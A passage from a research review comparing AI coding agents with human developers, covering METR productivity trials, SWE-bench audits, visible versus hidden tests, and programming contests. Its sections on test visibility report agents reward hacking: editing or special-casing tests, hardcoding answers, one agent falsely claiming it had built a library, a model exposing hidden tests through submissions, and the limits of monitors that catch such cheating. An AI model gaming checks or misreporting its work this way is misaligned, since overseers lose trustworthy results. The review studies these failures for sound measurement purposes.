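| Odds ratio | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The relative gap has shrunk, the gap in percentage points has grown, and the odds ratio is almost the same. The relative gap tends to shrink as success rates rise, because one scaffold can't solve 64% more tasks than another that already solves most of them. The two experiments also differ in tasks, scaffolds and spending. A direct test would run SWE-agent and the plain shell with each new generation of models on the same fresh tasks.

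Better models can also matter more than better scaffolds. Dhakal and colleagues kept Codex unchanged and replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which improved its results substantially. Adding security advice to the prompt did not improve them.

All of these scaffolds work mainly through text, whereas a developer can look at the running program. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to measure how much this ability helps an agent. It has 105 tasks in web, game and mobile development and in running online services. In one task, collecting a single item in a game raises the counter from zero to two. Agents attempt the tasks either with code and commands alone or with screenshots, mouse and keyboard as well, and the same hidden tests are used to score both setups.

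In some of the tasks, the instructions and the code fully define the correct behaviour, so the comparison isolates the benefit of seeing and operating the program. In others, the agent needs further material, such as an imported drawing. If that material is visible only on the screen, graphical access gives the agent extra information as well as a different interface, so researchers should report the two kinds of task separately.

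### Editors and bare shells for people

Direct evidence on how much a bare shell slows developers down is thin. The closest studies look at other changes of tool.

In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people, two thirds of them data journalists, to program interactive maps with three tools: a graphical editor that writes the code, GitHub Copilot with GPT-5, and a combined tool that accepted both mouse actions and written requests. With the combined tool, participants made only about 6% of their edits through written requests, mostly when they wanted to repeat a change many times or couldn't find the right control.

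With the graphical controls, people could look for a button that made the edit they wanted, instead of having to think of how to describe it. A shell also relies on recall, since the developer has to remember a command and its options. But maps are unusually well suited to graphical editing, and most of the participants weren't professional developers, so the 6% figure can't be applied to ordinary software work.

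A developer who moves to a bare shell must first learn or relearn the commands, and then works more slowly on every task because searching, moving between files and debugging take longer. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes in the developer's own editor. If relearning takes 15 minutes and everything else takes 20% longer, the first task takes 87 minutes, or 45% more. Over ten such tasks, the average falls to 73.5 minutes, or 22.5% more. Even an unpaid warm-up would reduce the distortion, but the simplest remedy is a paid practice period before timing starts.

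Changing the tools also affects some developers more than others. A developer who normally uses a terminal editor such as Neovim may lose almost nothing, while one who relies on a graphical debugger may lose a lot. Researchers can avoid most of this loss by letting people connect their own editors to the shared machine, which leaves the files, packages and tests unchanged.

An experiment could measure how much longer developers take in a shell than in their own editor by randomly assigning each developer's tasks to one or the other. It would need many tasks. METR's first trial of AI tools covered 246 tasks, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time with the tools. A trial of that size could easily miss a 10% effect. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many tasks, or nearly a thousand.

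### Human baselines with and without AI

An AI assistant is also a tool that a person may or may not have. Kwa and colleagues barred AI for most of their timed baselines but allowed it on the RE-Bench tasks, so "human performance" means something different under each rule.

A baseline without AI measures what people can do with their own knowledge, ordinary software and documentation. It stays fairly stable as AI improves, so researchers can compare this year's agents and last year's against the same standard. But it no longer describes how most developers work. The line between AI and ordinary software is also blurred. METR's first trial, for instance, banned autocomplete based on language models but allowed search engines, some of which use AI. Bans are also hard to enforce, and METR found three violations in 54 screen recordings.

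When developers can use AI, a human baseline measures what they achieve with the assistants available at the time. An agent that reaches the human average on RE-Bench has matched people who may have had help from earlier models. Such a baseline needs a date and a list of the tools, because newer assistants could change it even if people's skill stayed the same.

Allowing AI would cause a more serious problem for time horizons, which use human time to measure difficulty. If contractors could hand tasks to an agent, those it could do would take a few minutes of human time, while the others might take hours. Tasks would then count as short because AI could do them, and a new agent's time horizon would partly measure how closely its abilities resembled those of the agent the contractors had used.

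### METR's trial of experienced developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, measured how AI tools affect the working time of developers who know their code well. The 16 developers in this METR trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions.

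Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. Because the tasks were fixed before the coin flip, splitting the work into more pieces with AI couldn't make developers look more productive. Developers earned $150 an hour, recorded their screens, and reported the time they spent, including time on changes after review. When they could use AI, most worked in Cursor, an editor with a built-in assistant and agent, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

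The trial measured the effect as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be somewhat harder according to the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for that. Developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economics experts had predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts 38%. Even afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, so surveying developers is a poor substitute for timing them.

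The trial estimates the effect of allowing developers to use AI, which may differ from the effect of using it. Developers could ignore AI when they thought it wouldn't help, and they didn't use it in about 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge of the project. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it.

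A less familiar editor could also have slowed them down, since some normally worked in others, such as Neovim or PyCharm. However, most used similar editors in both conditions, and those developers still took 24% longer with AI. The editor is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although this comparison doesn't measure how much an unfamiliar editor slows developers in general.

Lack of practice with the AI tool is harder to rule out as a cause of the slowdown. Nearly all the developers had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only seven of the 16 (44%) had used Cursor. A sceptic can argue that the trial compared experts using their usual methods with beginners using a new one. Becker and colleagues gave everyone basic training and found a similar slowdown among developers who had used Cursor before. They also saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

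This evidence weakens the objection but doesn't refute it. Comparing seven developers with nine gives a very imprecise answer. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial is too small for firm conclusions about subgroups, and they classify below-average use of AI tools as a factor with an unclear effect. Fifty hours is also little practice compared with five years on a project. A better test would give half of a new group several months of coaching before the coin flips begin.

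### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

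METR regards these estimates as unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut developers' pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

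In an invented example, developers have 100 two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest. Using AI on all 100 would save 50 of 200 hours, or 25%. If the developers keep 40 of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, 60 tasks remain, and AI would save 10 of 120 hours, about 8%. The coin flip still assigns those 60 tasks fairly, but they don't represent the developers' usual work.

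An outside reanalysis supports this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 6% speed-up overall but 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Those are the tasks developers were most likely to hold back from the trial. The true effect is therefore probably larger than METR's estimates, but the trial can't show by how much.

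Agents also made working time harder to define. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and struggled to say how long the first task had taken. If a developer starts an agent, spends 50 minutes on another project and then reviews the patch for 10 minutes, the task took 10 minutes of attention and an hour of elapsed time. Researchers have to choose one of these measures before a trial starts, because a change in how developers count their time could look like a change in productivity.

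The follow-up doesn't settle the dispute over practice either, because the returning developers had better tools and probably more experience with them, and the trial can't separate the two effects. METR nevertheless thinks, partly from conversations with participants, that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

### Copilots and agents

Another experiment changed the type of AI tool instead of taking AI away. Chen and colleagues recruited 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot and had never used a coding agent. Each worked on the same type of task for 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent, in random order. The tasks included writing programs to analyse data from the web, adding features, and fixing bugs in existing projects.

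Task correctness was 35% higher with the agent, and participants spent about half as much of their own time. Much of the saving came from the agent setting up software environments and debugging by itself. Participants also reported less mental effort, but some had trouble understanding what the agent had done.

Every participant was familiar with Copilot and new to agents, so lack of practice with Copilot can't explain the agent's advantage. A stronger model is also an unlikely explanation, because the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was one of several models Copilot users could choose. However, the sample was small, and there were only two tasks of each type.

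These results don't contradict those of METR's first trial, which also ran in the first half of 2025. Chen and colleagues had no group working without AI, so their experiment can't show whether either tool was better than none. Their participants were students working on code they hadn't written, whereas METR's developers were experts on their own projects. Becker and colleagues say the METR results are consistent with a large speed-up for people working in unfamiliar code.

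### One fixed task with two models

After the problems with the second trial, METR tried a simpler design. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, every participant had the same task of making a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.) METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time.

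People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8. The experiment counted only active time, which excludes time people spent on something else while an agent ran. Participants also couldn't hold back tasks, and nobody had to work without AI.

The drawback is that the 1.8 is the speedup from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, so it doesn't measure the effect of either model relative to no AI. If people with Opus 4.6 were 1.5 times as fast as people without AI, those with Fable 5 would be 2.7 times as fast. If people with Opus 4.6 were half as fast as people without AI, those with Fable 5 would still be 10% slower than people without AI.

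The speed-up also doesn't measure the final result. Suppose the script originally takes 100 minutes and the Opus 4.6 group gets it down to 40. If the Fable 5 group passes 40 after 4.4 hours, the speed-up is 1.8 whether that group ends at 39 minutes or at 10. If progress has nearly stopped by then, a tiny difference in quality can look like a large time saving. A full study should therefore report both groups' results at several points.

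Assigning people instead of tasks also makes the estimate noisier. In METR's first trial, each developer did about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without, which helped cancel out differences in skill. In the pilot, an unusually good programmer in one group could shift the result. A single task, especially one with such a clear measure of success, also can't represent research as a whole.

### Uplift and unaided skill

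These trials measure uplift, the change in a person's performance when they get a tool. Uplift depends on how well the agent performs on its own, but also on the person's ability, how the two divide the work, and the effort of supervising the agent.

Suppose a job takes a person time *T*. The agent takes over a share *s* of it, and the person spends time *r* on prompting, waiting, checking and repairs. The new time is

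*T*′ = (1 − *s*)*T* + *r*

If an agent does half of a two-hour job, the person has one hour of work left. If supervising the agent takes 12 minutes, the job takes 72 minutes and the person works 1.67 times as fast. If supervision takes 83 minutes, the job takes 143 minutes, about 19% longer than without the agent, as in METR's first trial. Even if the agent did its half perfectly and needed no supervision, the person would be only twice as fast.

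Uplift can be negative even when an agent is fairly capable. Becker and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often implement the main part of a task on their own in several of the trial's projects, though they typically left out documentation and tests or broke the style rules. Yet developers in the trial, most of whom used that model or its predecessor, took longer with AI than without it.

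An agent can also help people with tasks it can't do alone. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that existing agents had failed, and their participants still did better with an agent than with Copilot. Testing the agent alone would have produced a score of zero and missed that benefit.

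## Visible and hidden tests

A developer or agent who can run the scorer's tests will find mistakes that one who can't run them misses. Researchers who compare developers with agents therefore have to decide which tests each can see, and their decision affects both the scores and what the scores measure.

### What a test reveals

A test shows what the program should do in a particular case, often more exactly than the written description. It also specifies names and formats, such as what to call a function or how to word an error message. Because work usually ends when the tests pass, they also show the solver when to stop.

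How much a solver learns from tests depends on the kind of access. A solver who can read a test's code can see what it checks and what output it expects. One who can only run the tests learns which ones fail, but may have to work out the right output alone. A single pass or fail result for the whole suite reveals even less. Error messages can, however, reveal what a test requires even when its code is hidden. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), a study of agents that rebuild apps from specifications, describes hidden checks whose failure messages could give away the exact text required.

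A visible test can also mislead. In the same study, an automated test typed a value into a web page before the page was ready to receive it, which real users don't do. The agent bypassed part of the web framework to make the test pass.

### One task under three rules

In an invented task, the solver has to write a function that splits a bill, given in cents, among a number of people. The description asks for shares that add up to the total and are as equal as possible, and for an error if the input is invalid. The suite has four tests:

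- 900 cents among three people must give 300, 300 and 300.
- 1,000 cents among three people must give 334, 333 and 333.
- 200 cents among three people must give 67, 67 and 66.
- 1,000 cents among zero people must raise the error that Python calls `ValueError`.

The description doesn't specify who pays the extra cents or which error to raise. The table shows how four possible functions would do, assuming they all raise the right error.

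| What the function does | Fits the description | 900 among 3 | 1,000 among 3 | 200 among 3 | 1,000 among 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges extra cents to the first people, one each | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Charges extra cents to the last people, one each | Yes | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Charges all extra cents to the first person | No | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Looks up stored answers to these four inputs | No | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

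When all tests are visible, the developer reads the suite, notices that the first people pay the extra cents, writes the function and stops when everything passes. The agent does the same, but faster. Both get full marks, but so would a solver who stored the four answers. With several hundred tests, the agent would also gain a time advantage, because it can read them all in seconds and rerun them after every edit.

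Suppose both solvers see the tests that split 900 and 1,000 cents, and the other tests are hidden. The 1,000-cent example shows that the first person pays a single extra cent, but neither example has two cents left over. A careless developer or agent might charge the whole remainder to the first person and still pass both examples. The hidden 200-cent test catches this mistake and also catches stored answers. Both solvers still have to guess which error to raise, but `ValueError` is the usual choice in Python.

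**All tests hidden.** The developer would normally ask who pays the extra cents but can't do so here. If half of all solvers make the last people pay them, half of the correct functions fail the hidden tests. Developers and agents can write their own tests, but those will contain the same guess as the code. An agent whose training data included the project may already know the convention, as a maintainer would.

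### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Each SWE-bench task comes from a pull request in one of 12 Python projects. The pull request contained a fix and tests for it. The agent gets the text of the issue and the old code, but doesn't see the fix or those tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the original fix is in place, so they check whether a patch solves the problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the fix, so they check whether a patch breaks anything else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups.

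The projects' developers wrote these tests to check a particular solution they already had, so a different correct solution can fail. In an example OpenAI gives from the machine learning library scikit-learn, a user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The project's developers decided to retire the setting, and the test requires a warning with the exact wording they agreed on while discussing the pull request. An agent that sees only the user's report could reasonably make the setting work instead, and would fail. As with the parser bug, a maintainer who took part in the discussion might pass.

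### OpenAI's audits

OpenAI has audited three versions of the benchmark. SWE-bench Pro, the newest, has longer tasks from a wider set of projects.

| Benchmark | Tasks examined | Reviewers per task | Judged flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 2024 | 1,699 chosen at random | 3 developers | 68.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | 138 that OpenAI's o3 often failed | At least 6 engineers | 59.4% |
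| SWE-bench Pro, later in 2026 | All 731 public tasks screened, 286 reviewed closely | 5 engineers, and separately AI agents with a researcher | 34.1% (engineers) or 27.4% (agents and researcher) |

For the 2024 audit, OpenAI recruited 93 developers experienced in Python. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI then chose 500 of the unflagged tasks to form SWE-bench Verified. The flagging rule was deliberately strict, since an objection from any one of a task's three reviewers was enough to remove it. If no two reviewers had objected to the same task, each would have needed to flag only about 20% of the tests to reach 61.1%. The true share of unfair tests was therefore probably lower than 61.1%.

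Even so, the filter roughly doubled GPT-4o's score with its best scaffold, from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the Verified version. The Verified version has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so flaws in the original benchmark must have caused some of the earlier failures.

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, to check whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one implementation. In one task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task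 description never mentions. Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide because they covered behaviour outside the description. For example, one pull request in the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 found hard, where faulty tests should be most common. It represents 82 tasks, about 16% of the full benchmark. If all 82 were impossible to solve, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time.

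Some models solved such tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that isn't in the description. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1, so it had apparently memorized the release notes. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce original fixes or task descriptions from memory.

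Contamination can make conditions unequal even when researchers hide the same tests from the developer and the agent. If the agent's model memorized what the tests require during training, the agent has information that the developer doesn't.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The reviewers found overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that cover too little. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a task whose instructions call for a single space while the hidden test requires two.

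The best score on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score means about 587 solved tasks, but only 531 tasks are sound by the lower of the two flaw counts. At least 56 of the solved tasks must therefore be flawed, or 105 by the engineers' count. Some of these passes could be due to weak tests, and others to lucky guesses or memorized answers.

### Wrong patches that pass

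The audits of SWE-bench Verified mainly looked for correct patches that fail the tests, while *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for wrong patches that pass. The researchers had GPT-4o write extra tests for each task, then ran these on the original fix and on the agents' patches that had already passed. If an agent's patch behaved differently from the original fix, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

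One task requires a curve-fitting function that can handle missing data in either of two variables, *x* and *y*. The original test covers only the case where both have gaps. An agent's patch passed that test but crashed when only *x* had gaps.

Yu and colleagues found weak tests in 36 tasks across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark with 300 tasks. They also found faults in the program that reads the test results, which sometimes read a line of commentary as the name of a test. Because of these two problems, 345 wrong patches had passed. After the corrections, 18 of 44 ranks changed on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of 45 on Verified.

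The scores changed much less than the ranks. The leading agent on SWE-bench Verified fell from 55% to 53.6%, and the runner-up fell from 54.2% to 53.6%, so they tied. An error of that size matters when two agents are nearly equal, but it would hardly affect a ten-point gap between agents and developers. Strict tests seem to be more common than weak ones in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's engineers found about 75 tasks with narrow or wide tests, while Yu and colleagues found 26 with weak tests, though neither search could find every case.

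The effect of both errors on a comparison is easy to calculate. Let *c* be the share of a group's solutions that are correct, *r* the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and *a* the share of wrong solutions that they accept. The group's score is then

score = *c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*a*

If *r* and *a* are the same for developers and agents, the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by (1 − *r* − *a*). With *r* at 20% and *a* at 10%, a true lead of 10 points would appear as 7. Faulty tests would make the lead look smaller but wouldn't reverse it.

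If the tests misjudge the two groups at different rates, they can reverse the ranking. Suppose developers are right on 70% of tasks and an agent on 65%. The tests reject 20% of the developers' correct solutions but only 5% of the agent's, because the agent learned the projects' conventions in training. The tests also accept 5% of the developers' wrong solutions and 15% of the agent's. The developers then score 57.5% and the agent 67%.

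### How visible scoring changes an agent's work

Agents' wrong solutions could pass the tests more often than human developers' would if the agents try to pass the tests instead of solving the task. Researchers use the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for getting a high score in a way the task's designer didn't intend.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding agents cheat to pass tests. It uses tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a set of competition-style problems, with the tests changed to contradict the task descriptions. The prompt tells agents to follow the description and to stop if a test is wrong, so an agent can pass only by breaking its instructions, for instance by editing the tests or writing code that treats the test's input as a special case.

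GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, but only 2.9% of the competition-style problems with the same kind of change. It passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks when the tests contradicted each other. Adding an option to flag the task for a human cut that rate to 9%.

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the rate fell almost to zero. This was nearly certain to happen, because an agent that can't see a wrong expected value will rarely produce it by accident. The result shows that hiding tests prevents this kind of gaming, but not that it makes an agent more inclined to follow instructions. Hiding the tests also made agents do worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored their performance and blocked some of the gaming.

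*ImpossibleBench* covers the unusual case where the tests are wrong. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) used a suite of 222 correct tests. Two agents had to rebuild a data table from one web framework in another, as a reusable library. In six runs the agents had no access to the suite. In the other twelve they could run it at any time and see each test's name and result, but not its code.

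Without the suite, the agents passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the eleven runs where they used it, they passed 221 or 222. But the suite tested the table on a demonstration page, and in seven of those eleven runs the agent wrote some of the table's behaviour directly into that page, while the matching parts of the library were missing or never used. One agent reported that it had finished the table and passed all the tests, although it had built no library.

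Visible tests thus helped the agents finish dozens of behaviours they would otherwise have left out, but also drew their attention away from requirements the tests didn't cover. The study shows that a visible test suite can raise the score and lower the quality of the product in the same run. It can't show how common this is, because it covered only two agents and one task, with three runs in each condition.

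*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared visible and hidden tests across 30 larger tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden ones combine features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and filtering separately, and the hidden ones might run a query that needs both. Nearly all the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points. The larger gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, and stronger models had smaller gaps.

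Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating the whole gap as reward hacking. Their reason is that the description already requires the features to work together, but combining features is harder than building them one by one, so an honest programmer who made ordinary mistakes would also have a gap. Some cases are clearly reward hacking, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that consisted of stored answers to the visible tests. But without developers' scores on the same tasks, nobody can tell how much of the average gap is reward hacking and how much is ordinary mistakes.

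Rates from 2026 vary too much for any one figure to describe current agents. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 13 models took improper shortcuts in between 0% and 13.9% of cases. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, collects much higher figures. In early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the task in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. The company Cursor had 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro reviewed by a model, which classified 63% of the successes as finding a known solution instead of working one out. These figures count different things, since an attempt to game a test may fail, and looking up a published fix is different from tampering with a scorer.

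Telling agents not to cheat has had mixed results. The strictest instructions in *ImpossibleBench* cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the competition-style problems from 92% to 1%. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, reward hacking fell only from 80% to 70% when the prompt asked agents not to do it, and rose to 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended.

Hiding the tests isn't always enough. According to Rogero, METR reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had used its intermediate submissions to expose a task's hidden tests. Models with internet access can also look up benchmark answers. NIST, the US standards agency, describes how the evaluation company Scale AI caught models doing this. Blocking one site that hosts many benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%.

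### Whether people respond in the same way

People also work towards visible targets. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) describes a university course in which students built software with agents and had a target of 100,000 lines of code. Some students had their agents add filler. Without it, the total for all projects falls from 781,000 lines to about 380,000, and only one project still reaches the target.

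This is weak evidence about how developers treat tests. A line count is a much cruder target than a test suite, and the students were working for a grade. They also had agents to do the padding, which would have been tedious by hand. Still, the study suggests that people will game a score when it is easy and they have a reason to. METR's checks on its contractors' recordings guard against the same risk.

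Professional habits could make human developers more or less likely to write code that only satisfies the visible tests. In test-driven development, programmers write a test before the code and then work until it passes, so passing a visible test is their normal signal to stop. But they usually write the test themselves and know what it leaves out. They may also have to maintain the code later, which gives them a good reason not to hardcode the expected answers, but a contractor in a timed comparison doesn't have that reason.

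*ImpossibleBench*, *Building to the Test* and *SpecBench* tested agents but not developers, so they can't show whether visible tests change agents' work more than people's. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning agents and developers to the three rules from the bill example, then scoring all their code with the same additional tests, which neither group had seen. If visible tests widened the gap between scores on the visible and additional tests more for agents than for developers, showing both groups the full suite would favour the agents.

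### Remedies and their costs

**Visible examples with hidden checks** show developers and agents which names and formats to use without rewarding stored answers. The hidden checks work best if they test properties instead of one exact output. For the bill task, a check could try random totals and confirm that the shares add up and differ by no more than one cent, accepting extra cents at either end of the list. This design affects comparability little, because developers and agents see the same examples, but it reduces realism more, because developers at work can usually run the whole suite and fix what fails. Hidden checks may also add little to cheat detection. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that they improved only slightly on a language model that read the agents' work.

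**Equal feedback budgets** limit how often each side can run the scoring tests, much as some programming contests limit submissions. The detail in the feedback also matters, because ten runs of a four-test suite can give up to 40 yes-or-no answers if the suite reports each test's result, but only ten if it reports just an overall verdict.

Agents can improve their results even when they are told only that their code failed. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the agent's earlier code. The agents tended to stop once their own tests passed, and on average they completed 51% of the chains. They completed 59% when they were told after each failed request that verification had failed and were given one chance to repair the code. Naming the failing test helped them repair more of their mistakes. Without such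 help, they were right about whether finished code was correct only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

The same budget of test runs can still affect agents and developers differently. An agent may use ten runs in a few minutes, while a developer who thinks carefully between runs may use three in an hour. A strict limit also makes the work less realistic, since developers don't normally ration their tests. A fair compromise is to give both unlimited runs of the visible tests and the same small number of verdicts from the hidden tests.

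**Better specifications** address the cause of unfair tests. If one more sentence in the bill task said who pays the extra cents, a test that required that order would be fair. But people take longer than agents to read long specifications, which slightly favours agents when there is a time limit. Detailed specifications also remove the part of the job that involves working out what a vague request means. The research group Epoch AI points out that SWE-bench Verified favours clearly written issues with an unambiguous solution, and that an experienced engineer could complete around 90% of its fixes in under an hour. A high score on it is therefore weaker evidence of how well an agent handles vague requests.

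Human inspection can find both kinds of error, including a valid solution that fails the tests and a library that nothing uses. Automated reviewers cost less but miss a lot. In Zhong and colleagues' study, models that monitored agents' work caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on competition-style problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks.

Inspection is realistic because most teams review code before merging it. Maintainers' reviews of patches that pass their tests are a separate source of evidence. But inspection makes scores less comparable, because reviewers disagree with one another and may be harsher or kinder if they recognize an agent's style. It also takes a lot of work. OpenAI's 2024 audit needed three reviews of each of 1,699 tasks, or 5,097 in all, and these did not include scoring any new patches. Researchers could inspect a random sample of passes and failures from both developers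 and agents, without telling reviewers who wrote each patch. They could then estimate *r* and *a* separately for each group and use the estimates to correct the scores.

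## Programming contests with the same problems and judge

Programming contests score every entrant with the same hidden tests and produce a human baseline that researchers don't have to pay for. People and AI systems have both competed in three of the best-known contests: the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for high school students; the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams; and the AtCoder World Tour Finals, which bring some of the world's best competitive programmers to Japan each year.

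### Why contests come close to a fair test

The organizers write new problems for each contest, so neither people nor models can have seen the answers. The problem statements are complete, so nobody gains from knowing a project's history. All entrants have the same time limit, and one judge runs their programs on the same inputs with the same limits on running time and memory.

Contestants are also experts who want to win, whereas METR's contractors could often earn more by abandoning a hard task. The first prize at AtCoder's 2026 heuristic final was a million yen, with another 600,000 yen for beating the AI entry, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026).

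The rules differ between contests. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of IOI and ICPC, and AtCoder publishes its own.

| | IOI | ICPC World Finals | AtCoder heuristic final | AtCoder algorithm final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Individuals | Teams of three sharing one computer | Individuals | Individuals |
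| Time | Two sessions of five hours | Five hours | Ten hours in 2025, two days in 2026 | Seven hours in 2026 |
| Problems | 6 | 12 in 2025 | 1, with no known best answer | 5 in 2026 |
| Scoring | Partial credit for subtasks | All tests must pass | Quality of the solution on new inputs | Points for each solved problem |
| Submissions | At most 50 per problem | 20-minute penalty for each wrong one on a solved problem | Five-minute wait between them, and only the last counts | Five-minute penalty for each wrong one |

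### What the rules leave unequal

A contestant writes one program at a time, while an AI system can write hundreds in parallel. During IOI 2026, Ficek and colleagues' system used up to 760 NVIDIA data-center chips. It could generate up to 1,800 candidate programs for each of the six problems, or 18 a minute over the ten hours of the contest.

Typing speed matters most at ICPC, where three people share a keyboard. It matters less in AtCoder's algorithm final. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, says its problems take a lot of thought but are relatively easy to code, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

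Team size has no clear equivalent for an AI system. An entry may combine several models, or run one model many times and have it choose among the results. Human contestants also get tired. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reports that Dębiak was exhausted after the 2025 heuristic final and had apparently hardly slept during three days of competitions.

LLMs and human contestants both train on old problems, but on very different scales. Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 problems, which would take a student 20 years to solve at three a day.

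A submission limit that applies to everyone may restrict only one side. IOI allows 50 submissions for each of six problems, or 300 in ten hours, which is one every two minutes. People rarely need that many because hardly anyone could write and check programs that quickly, but the limit can decide the result for a system with thousands of candidate programs.

### One system under two submission limits

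OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the 2024 olympiad, with the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the contestants. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the system chose what to submit:

1. It treated each subtask as a separate problem and generated 10,000 candidate programs for it.
2. It wrote programs that produce random test inputs, and others that check whether an input is valid. It kept 256 inputs that had passed at least 75% of the checks.
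3. It ran the candidates on these inputs and grouped those whose outputs all matched, to avoid spending several submissions on programs that behave identically.
4. It ranked the groups with a learned scoring function, and penalized programs that failed the public examples or its own tests.
5. It submitted the best program from the best group for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest subtasks.

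OpenAI also calculated what the system would have scored with random choices, and with a limit of 10,000 submissions per problem.

| Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 | Standing among contestants |
|---|---|---|
| 50, chosen at random | 156 (average) | Below the 49th percentile |
| 50, chosen by the system | 213 | 49th percentile |
| 10,000, with no selection | 362.14 | Just above the gold medal threshold of about 360 |

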